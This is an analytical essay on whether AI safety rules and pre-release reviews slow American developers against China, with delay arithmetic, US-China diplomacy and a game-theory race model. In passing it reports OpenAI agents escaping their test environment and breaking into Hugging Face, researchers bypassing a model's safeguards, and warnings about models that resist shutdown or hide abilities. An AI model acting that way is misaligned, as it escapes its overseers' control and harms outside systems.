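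Counting releases is a crude test because a company can give a minor update a new version number. AI also did more of the companies' own research in 2026, so they might have released models even faster without SB 53. But the law is unlikely to have had a large effect, because it has no waiting period and the leading developers already had safety frameworks when it took effect.

Some delays do have a known cause:

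| What stopped | When in 2026 | Length | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| All access to Fable 5 | From 12 June | 19 days | Anthropic, to comply with Commerce Department export controls |
| General release of GPT-5.6 | From 26 June | 13 days | OpenAI, at the government's request |
| Parts of OpenAI's frontier development | August | Not public | OpenAI, after its agents broke into another company's systems |
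| Release of GPT-6.1 | Late September | Not public | OpenAI |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | From November | At least six weeks | Anthropic |

The controls on Fable 5 applied to foreign nationals, even those inside the United States (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government had acted after researchers at Amazon bypassed the model's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. When Anthropic investigated, it found that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. If that is right, the suspension did little for security. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, although CAISI's testers agreed that its safeguards were very strong. The fix, a new filter, blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

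The delay to GPT-5.6 is harder to measure. From 26 June, OpenAI offered it only to about 20 companies that the government had approved, and officials had already been previewing it for a month, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The federal process therefore lasted about six weeks, but OpenAI says it spent several weeks of that time testing and strengthening the model's safeguards. The company also objected to this kind of government access becoming the norm, saying it kept the model from people who needed it, including those who defend computer systems. In Stan's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" during the talks. Some of those changes might have been needed anyway, so the 13 days of restricted release are a reasonable estimate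 of the extra delay but not an exact one.

Both cases came before the government finished its testing framework. Reviews may have become quicker since, but outsiders can't tell because the framework is still unpublished.

Developers have delayed their own work too. OpenAI paused GPT-6 Astra after it triggered the company's safety protocols about a month before its release (Fadilpašić, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, 2026). This may have been part of the wider pause that August, which Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) attributes to OpenAI agents escaping their intended environment and compromising Hugging Face. At the end of September, OpenAI also pulled the planned release of GPT-6.1 (Hale, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, 2026).

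The longest delay of known length is Anthropic's. The company postponed pretraining, the main stage of training, for its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the decision, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a delay to a release, but the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) refers to pretraining. The difference matters because delaying pretraining holds up the next model itself, whereas a company can keep doing research while a finished model waits for release.

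However, six weeks without pretraining may not mean six weeks of lost progress. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would use its chips for the later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway. The company hasn't published enough to answer that.

### Waiting times in China

The CAC doesn't publish how long its reviews take, so Sabio's estimate of several months for a full filing is hard to check.

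Two well-known cases suggest the wait can be long. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 and opened it to the general public on 31 August, 168 days later. Baidu spent part of that time waiting for the rules themselves, which took effect only that August. Apple began offering Apple Intelligence in the US in October 2024, but the CAC didn't announce a filing for Apple's AI in China until July 2026. Apple also had to find a Chinese partner for its AI during a trade war, so the filing rules account for only some of those 21 months.

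The filing rules don't cover training or sales abroad, so they should affect how soon ordinary Chinese users get Chinese models more than how capable those models are.

### A worked example: the 30-day review

Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the Trump administration considered mandatory reviews before choosing voluntary ones. If the US government did require a 30-day review of every frontier model before release, the effect on the American lead would depend mainly on whether developers could keep working during the review.

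If *r* is the delay to each release and *p* is the development time lost between one model and the next, then model number *n* comes out late by

*r* + (*n* − 1) × *p* days.

If development continues during each 30-day review, *p* is zero. The first and fourth models both come out 30 days late, because the company trained the later models while officials were reviewing the earlier ones. If development stops during each review, *p* is 30, and the fourth model comes out 120 days late.

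The table applies this to two estimates of how far Chinese models lag. The first is 93 days, for the best open-weight Chinese model in early December. The second, from CAISI, is eight months, or about 240 days. A negative number means the Chinese model would come out first.

| Rule | Delay to the fourth model | Lead left from 93 days | Lead left from 240 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day review, half of it during the company's own tests | 15 days | 78 | 225 |
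| 30-day review, development continues | 30 days | 63 | 210 |
| One six-week training pause | 42 days | 51 | 198 |
| 30-day review and a 14-day wait before using each model for research | About 45 days | 48 | 195 |
| 30-day review, development stops each time | 120 days | −27 | 120 |
| Six-week training pause before every model | 168 days | −75 | 72 |

The row with the 14-day wait is based on an experiment at Anthropic. The company plans to wait two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Suppose such a model makes research 1.5 times as fast. With it, researchers could do 21 days' worth of work in those two weeks instead of 14. The missing seven days' worth would take about five days at the new speed, so each wait delays research by about five days.

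A single review or pause delays a developer by a few weeks, even under pessimistic assumptions. Repeated interruptions are much more damaging. If American developers released four models in less than a year, a mandatory pause before each one could use up a three-month lead in that time.

The example leaves out three things that could change the result. If Chinese developers rely on distillation, delaying an American release could delay them too. A delay also postpones revenue that a company might need to buy chips. And if the public had to wait another month after trusted partners got the model, which the June order allows, the total delay would be 60 days and a 93-day lead would fall to 33.

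A 30-day review would reduce the measured lead by a month even if American researchers lost no time. An agency that needed the best model for its own work could use it during the review.

Uncertainty about whether a model will be reviewed could delay developers more than the review itself. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know beforehand whether a model will meet the classified threshold. Without knowing that, a company will find it hard to promise customers a launch date.

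### What other regulated industries show

Economists have studied the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018, more closely than any AI law. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared start-ups in the EU and the US before and after that date, and found that the number of investment deals in the EU fell by about a quarter relative to the US. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found that about a third of the apps on Google's store disappeared and the number of new apps fell by half.

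These effects are large, and they are evidence against the claim that regulating technology is harmless. But the GDPR studies are probably a poor guide to the effects of SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The GDPR covers small companies as well as large ones and limits their use of personal data, which many of them built their products on. The main duties in the state AI laws apply only to a few very large developers, and the laws don't limit compute, data or research. The GDPR studies would be a better guide to a law that made every start-up adapting an open-weight model pay for an audit.

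Rules for large companies can also affect small ones that are growing. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen studied French labour rules that apply once a company has 50 employees. Companies just below the limit innovated less, apparently because growth would have brought new costs, and the researchers estimated that this reduced innovation in France by about 5%. A company with $480 million in revenue might likewise hesitate to cross the state AI laws' $500 million line, but that seems unlikely when compliance costs so little and investors expect revenue to double.

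Medical device approval is a closer comparison for testing AI models before release. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first company to seek US approval for a new type of high-risk device waited about seven months longer than companies that followed with similar products. Much of the difference seemed to arise because regulators had not settled what evidence they wanted. In June, officials were likewise reviewing GPT-5.6 without a finished framework. Publishing clear criteria might therefore shorten reviews, although the government has reasons to keep a hacking benchmark secret.

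A deadline limits how long developers wait but can make the review worse. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs the US regulator approved just before its deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons. A 30-day limit on AI reviews could have the same effect if an agency as small as CAISI had to finish several at once.

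Testing holds back an AI developer less than a drug approval process of the same length holds back a drug company, because the developer can use its model internally as soon as training ends. A drug company can't sell a new drug before it is approved, and the clinical trials take years.

### Why comparing the two countries proves little

Comparing American and Chinese progress does not show whether safety rules have slowed developers. Any effect of SB 53 would be tiny next to the gaps between the two countries in computing power, money and experience with very large training runs, and China has its own pre-release rules.

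Comparing dates doesn't show whether safety requirements slowed developers. The lag of the best open Chinese models at release roughly halved between January 2025 and November 2026. SB 53 took effect during that time, but Moonshot and its rivals also made much better models, so the law may not be the cause. The American lead grew in November while SB 53 was still in force, but that doesn't show that the law helped. Anthropic's pause in pretraining can't explain any ranking from 2026, because it affects a model that hasn't been released yet.

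A better method is to follow one company's product across places with different rules. Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in about 180 countries on 10 May 2023 but didn't launch it in the EU until 13 July, after the Irish privacy regulator asked for more information. The product and the company were the same, so privacy regulation is the likely cause of the two-month gap. This is good evidence that regulators can delay a launch, but not that they slowed Google's work on the model, since its researchers could keep improving it throughout.

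Researchers could also compare developers just above and below the revenue threshold in the state laws, but too few companies are that size for the results to mean much.

### Whether requirements can help developers compete

A safety requirement could most plausibly preserve a lead by protecting model weights from theft. A company that stole an American model's weights would get the model's abilities without paying for the training. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights, but it doesn't set a security standard.

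Anthropic's pause gives a rough idea of what that protection is worth. If a theft would wipe out a 93-day lead, a 42-day pause saves more time than it loses, on average, only if it lowers the chance of a theft by at least 45 percentage points. With a 240-day lead, the threshold is 18 points. Reductions that large are hard to achieve, so a developer that cares only about its lead should try to improve security while training continues. The case for a pause is stronger if theft would also give a hostile government a dangerous hacking tool. This argument rests on arithmetic, and there seems to be no publicly confirmed theft of a leading American model's weights to test it against.

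Preventing incidents can also save time. OpenAI stopped parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic lost access to its best product for 19 days because of a weakness in its safeguards. Tests that caught such problems earlier could have taken less time than the interruptions did. But these are only two cases, and both companies already tested their models heavily. Nobody knows which incidents a legal requirement would have prevented.

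Johnson reports that Amodei believes a rule allowing companies to train only with adequate safeguards would encourage them to build safer technology, because better safeguards would let them resume training sooner. Research on pollution rules offers some support. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed two decades of studies and found fairly good evidence that environmental regulation leads companies to innovate, but mixed evidence that it makes them more competitive overall.

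The evidence on customer trust is weakest. A bank or hospital may well prefer a supplier with an independent audit, but there is little data on how often an audit decides a sale. Chinese models are popular on OpenRouter even though CAISI found weak safeguards in one of DeepSeek's, which suggests that many developers there care more about price than about safeguards. Strong safeguards can also annoy customers, as Anthropic acknowledged when its new filter began blocking ordinary debugging requests.

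## The argument that safety rules would cost the US its lead

The race argument has four premises:

1. Safety requirements slow American developers down.
2. The delay is large compared with the American lead.
3. China would not slow down as well.
4. Losing the lead would be worse than the dangers that the requirements reduce.

Whether the premises hold depends on the rule. Someone could accept all of them for a ban on training and still support incident reporting, which takes lawyers a few days. The evidence on delays is against the first two premises for the rules that exist now. No safety law is known to have delayed an American frontier model, and it would take repeated stops to use up a lead of three to eight months.

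### Who makes the argument and who rejects it

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said at a press conference on 15 September 2026 that the US "cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI" because "we will lose our edge to China" (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). But most of the safety bills before Congress would require testing, audits or reports, which are much harder to argue against than a moratorium.

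Johnson also said that companies could regulate themselves and should slow down if they wanted to. This is hard to reconcile with his worry about China, since a six-week pause causes the same delay whether Congress or a company orders it. He could reply that a company can end its own pause as soon as a rival catches up, while a law takes longer to change.

President Trump called off the signing of his AI order in May, citing the US lead over China. In November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the US would "oppose any form of robust regulation", though he also said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management (IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026)). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, calls the US lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks (AsiaOne's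 *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

Many of the politicians who want safety rules also want the US to stay ahead. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, is one of the strongest critics of China in Congress. In January 2025 he introduced a bill to cut most AI trade and research ties with the country. He also wants the Energy Department to test advanced models, and told Roll Call that the administration's informal testing needed "a little more process around it". Jay Obernolte, the Republican behind the FRONTIER Act, says oversight need not undermine American innovation. Both men seem to agree that the lead matters but reject the claim that safety requirements would slow the US down much.

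Democrats have put more weight on the dangers. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, called for independent testing and "real safeguards" on the day Johnson spoke. Representative Ted Lieu urged support for his and Republican Nathaniel Moran's bill, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model's shutdown. Senator Mark Warner welcomed Trump's June order but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered" the need for something it had dismantled a year earlier, Newsday (2026) reported.

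Some Republicans take a middle position. Senator Thom Tillis rejected Trump's description of the AI danger as a "hoax", but wanted the industry to write its own rules first and Congress to turn some of them into law later.

### What China has proposed and signed

China's international proposals are mostly about sharing AI, with safety as one part. On 17 July 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission and other departments published an action plan on AI cooperation at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to Global Times' *China issues action plan for AI cooperation, development* (2026), the plan covers eight areas: data, computing power, ecosystems, industry, talent, rules and standards, governance, and ethics. The departments want easier data flows across borders, computing services for developing countries and wider sharing of open-source AI. They also promise stronger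 cooperation on AI security, but the reported measures don't limit what a developer may train.

The day before, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier. Its headquarters will be in Shanghai, and its founding members include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)). Its stated aim is to make AI beneficial, safe and fair.

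An organisation like this could help poorer countries get computing power and advice. It is less likely to slow the development of frontier models, because China is the only one of those six members that makes them. It also serves China's interests by giving Beijing a leading role in writing standards and creating customers for Chinese AI. China could have these motives and still be sincere about safety, but the membership and the action plan are better evidence that it wants influence than that it is willing to slow down.

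### What the two governments have agreed

Chinese and American officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to resume government talks on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)).

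The first round took place in September as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the meeting in New York, Bessent proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) that the negotiators did not discuss chip export controls. Leaving them out probably made agreement easier, but they are the AI policy that Beijing most wants Washington to change.

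Trump and Xi approved the alert channel, along with a regular dialogue, during Xi's state visit to Washington later that week. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the announcement in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) called it AI. More seriously, the governments didn't say which incidents would justify using the channel or what they would tell each other, as Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

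If an American company's AI agent broke out of a test and got into a Chinese hospital's computers, the hospital's security staff would see an attack from American servers, and Beijing might suspect the US government. A quick call from the White House could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but the White House can pass on only what it knows, and no federal law requires the company to report the incident. California and New York will both have reporting rules from January. A federal requirement might make the channel between the two governments more useful, as well as making developers more accountable.

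In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to share good practices for testing models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination on AI's security risks and said AI should always stay under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). The next day Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI.

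Bessent described that agreement in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any" military decision AI makes, then that no "major" military operation should start without a human. Under the second, narrower version, an army could let a drone choose and attack a single target without human approval, as long as a person had ordered the wider operation. Neither version affects how fast a company may develop a civilian model.

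The leaders are due to meet once more in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Whether either side would keep a bargain

Chinese officials also have reasons to worry about dangerous AI. The Party wants control over anything that could threaten its rule, and China's cybersecurity standards committee has warned about models that resist shutdown or hide their abilities. But Chinese developers are behind, and a pause by both sides would keep them behind, so Beijing would probably want something in return for agreeing to one, such as more chips.

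Each side also doubts the other's motives. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators claimed Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing the race, and that they expected it to tighten its controls anyway. Trump's science adviser accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), a conservative analysis of the May summit, concluded that strategic competition was unchanged and that Washington should expect to test China's commitments.

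Past agreements give some support to the doubters. In 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would use hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies. A security firm found that Chinese intrusions had fallen by 2016, though the decline had started before the agreement. In 2018 a senior NSA official said that China was breaking the agreement. China has also sometimes refused or suspended talks during disputes, so it might not answer an incident channel in a crisis, when the channel would be most useful. In February 2023 its defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, and in July 2024 Beijing suspended nuclear arms talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

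Beijing has reason for doubt too. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day, and the US has changed direction on chip rules several times. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further limited China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents in other countries. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new limits to test the improvement in relations.

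A promise to slow down AI development would be harder to check than most arms agreements. Instruments in other countries can detect a nuclear test. Satellite photographs can show a large data centre, but not whether its chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers. Inspectors would need access to the machines or their records, and neither government is likely to let the other inspect its most valuable companies. Chinese training runs on rented American chips might be easier to check, because the cloud company can see how much computing power its customer uses.

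Smaller agreements need less trust. For example, if China describes a useful way to test whether a model can hack, American testers can try it themselves. Former US officials also argue that AI safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before an emergency happens.

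The claim that China would not slow down is well supported if it means that China has not promised to. Whether it would slow down as part of a deal is unknown, because the US has not publicly offered one and Trump opposes limits on his own companies. If a safety rule delays American developers by a few days, the US doesn't need China to match it.

### A model of the race

The last premise compares the harm of losing the lead with the harm of an AI disaster. If losing the lead would be half as bad as a disaster, a rule that raised the chance of losing it by two percentage points would be worth having only if it cut the chance of a disaster by more than one point. Nobody can measure these numbers well. The two probabilities also affect each other, because a developer that fears losing may take more risks. Game theory can help analyze that interaction.

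The best-known model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In it, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins, so precautions slow a team down.

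The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is the team's aversion to losing. Everyone gets 0 in a disaster. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of its nearest rival by Δ. The leader's safety is then limited by what the rival would do:

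1. To win, the rival must have the higher score, so it has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ.
2. Its AI would then work with a probability of about *s* − Δ, so that is also its expected payoff from overtaking.
3. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s* and the rival gets 1 − *e*. Its expected payoff is *s* × (1 − *e*).
4. It prefers to stay behind as long as *s* × (1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ. This simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ / *e*.

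The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses

*s* = Δ / *e*,

or 1 if Δ is larger than *e*. This is the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give.

If the lead is 0.3 and the rival's aversion to losing is 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of at most 0.3 without being overtaken, and the chance of a disaster is 70%. If the aversion is 0.5, the leader can double its safety level to 0.6, and the chance falls to 40%. The rival's expected payoff is then 0.3 whether it overtakes or stays behind. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.7 instead, the rival would overtake, because its expected payoff would be 0.4 from overtaking and 0.35 from staying behind.

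| Lead | Chance of disaster if *e* = 1 | Chance of disaster if *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |

### Why the model supports both sides

A larger lead gives developers more time to take safety precautions without falling behind. This supports protecting the American lead, for example with export controls, but only if developers use the time for precautions. A country that refused every safety requirement to preserve its lead would get no safety benefit from it.

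Greater hostility reduces safety, which supports the case for talks with China. A single policy can increase both the American lead and hostility. Suppose new chip controls raised the American lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but also raised China's aversion to losing from 0.5 to 0.8. The leader's safety would fall from 0.6 to 0.5, so the world would be in more danger even though the US was further ahead.

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same aversion to losing, but the steps above use only the rival's. If the US is ahead, China's aversion to losing therefore limits how careful American developers can be. American politicians usually talk about how much the US would mind losing to China, which doesn't affect the leader's safety in this version of the model.

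The race argument is at its strongest where the model also shows that a law that went too far could make everyone less safe. With the lead still at 0.3 and China's aversion still at 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. If an American law demanded 0.8, the Chinese team could and would win with a safety level just below 0.5. The US would lose its lead, and the chance of a disaster would rise from 40% to 50%.

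However, the US has several leading developers, and OpenAI and Anthropic are closer to each other than to any Chinese company. Suppose the best American team is 0.05 ahead of another American team and 0.3 ahead of the best Chinese one, and every team has an aversion of 0.5. Competition between the American teams then reduces the leader's safety to 0.1, and the chance of a disaster is 90%. A law that required both American teams to reach 0.6 would reduce that chance to 40% without letting China win.

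The number of teams and what they know also matter. With two teams, *e* at 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the chance of a disaster is 50% if no team knows any capability, including its own. It rises to 67% if both teams know both capabilities, and to 83% if there are five teams that all know each other's capabilities. The risk rises because a team that sees a rival close behind has more reason to cut its precautions. This is a possible argument against talks that reveal each country's abilities, though such talks could reduce risk if either side wrongly believed the race was close.

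### What the model leaves out

The numbers in these examples can't be used to predict the real chance of a disaster, because nobody knows how to convert a 93-day lead into a value of Δ or how to measure China's aversion to losing. The model also simplifies the race in ways that affect the argument.

In the model, the winner's AI either works or causes a disaster in which everyone loses everything. Most accidents so far have been much smaller, such as agents getting into other companies' computers. A developer may learn from a small accident and become safer, which can't happen in the model. Companies may also suffer only a small part of the harm from a disaster, so they could choose less safety than a team in the model would.

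The argument assumes that the follower can't steal the leader's model weights or train on its models' answers. If it could, the leader's racing ahead would help the follower too, and safety precautions such as securing the weights would protect the lead.

**The model leaves out gradual gains.** Its teams race to a single finish line. A losing team can benefit if the winner's AI works, but it gains nothing from its own progress along the way. So far, the country in second place has been able to sell AI, use it in factories and catch up with its next release. If that continues, losing the lead for six months would be unpleasant but far from a disaster, which weakens the case for taking risks to avoid it. A single finish line will look more realistic if AI starts to improve itself very quickly.

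In the model, teams choose their own level of safety, and no regulator can set a minimum or punish a team that ignores it. A participant in *ai arms race*, an online discussion of the model, suggested adding one to the equations. The participant also thought that developers would have their own reasons to be safe, since an unreliable AI doesn't work well in the real world. In that case, precautions would sometimes speed a team up, and safety and speed would conflict less.

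Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications in their model, including that real teams are uncertain about each other's abilities and may differ in how hostile they are. The model is still useful because it shows that the size of the lead can't settle the question on its own. The answer also depends on how the other side would react and what developers would do with the extra time.

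### Whether "race" is the right word

A more basic objection is that China and the US are not pursuing the same goal. China's published plans focus mainly on spreading AI through the economy, while Trump has said that the main thing in AI is to beat China, as Berkowitz notes. In Shenzhen, Xi called AI an engine of growth and urged the region's governments to use it to upgrade their industries. The State Council's AI Plus opinions also promote an open-source AI ecosystem. If the Chinese government expected the first country to build advanced AI to win everything, it would have little reason to encourage its companies to give away their best models.

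This is a strong objection to the idea that the race has a single finish line. If Beijing mainly wants better factories, it could still get them even if an American company builds the first superhuman researcher. In the model's terms, China would be less averse to losing, and American developers could take more safety precautions.

The usual reply is that two countries can compete without having the same goal. An American model that can hack threatens Chinese networks regardless of what China's Five-Year Plan says about using AI in hospitals, and a Chinese one would likewise threaten American networks. DeepSeek is already aiming for AGI, and Beijing could fund that effort much more heavily if it thought the US was about to succeed. Its published plans are weak evidence of what it would do in that situation.

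Both points have some force. "Race" is a fair description of the competition for hacking tools and military AI, where being a few months ahead can matter a great deal, but a poor one of the effort to get AI into steel mills and schools, where both countries can succeed. American politicians who call all of it a race may also make the most dangerous part worse, because Chinese leaders who hear that the US intends to win everything have more reason to fear coming second.
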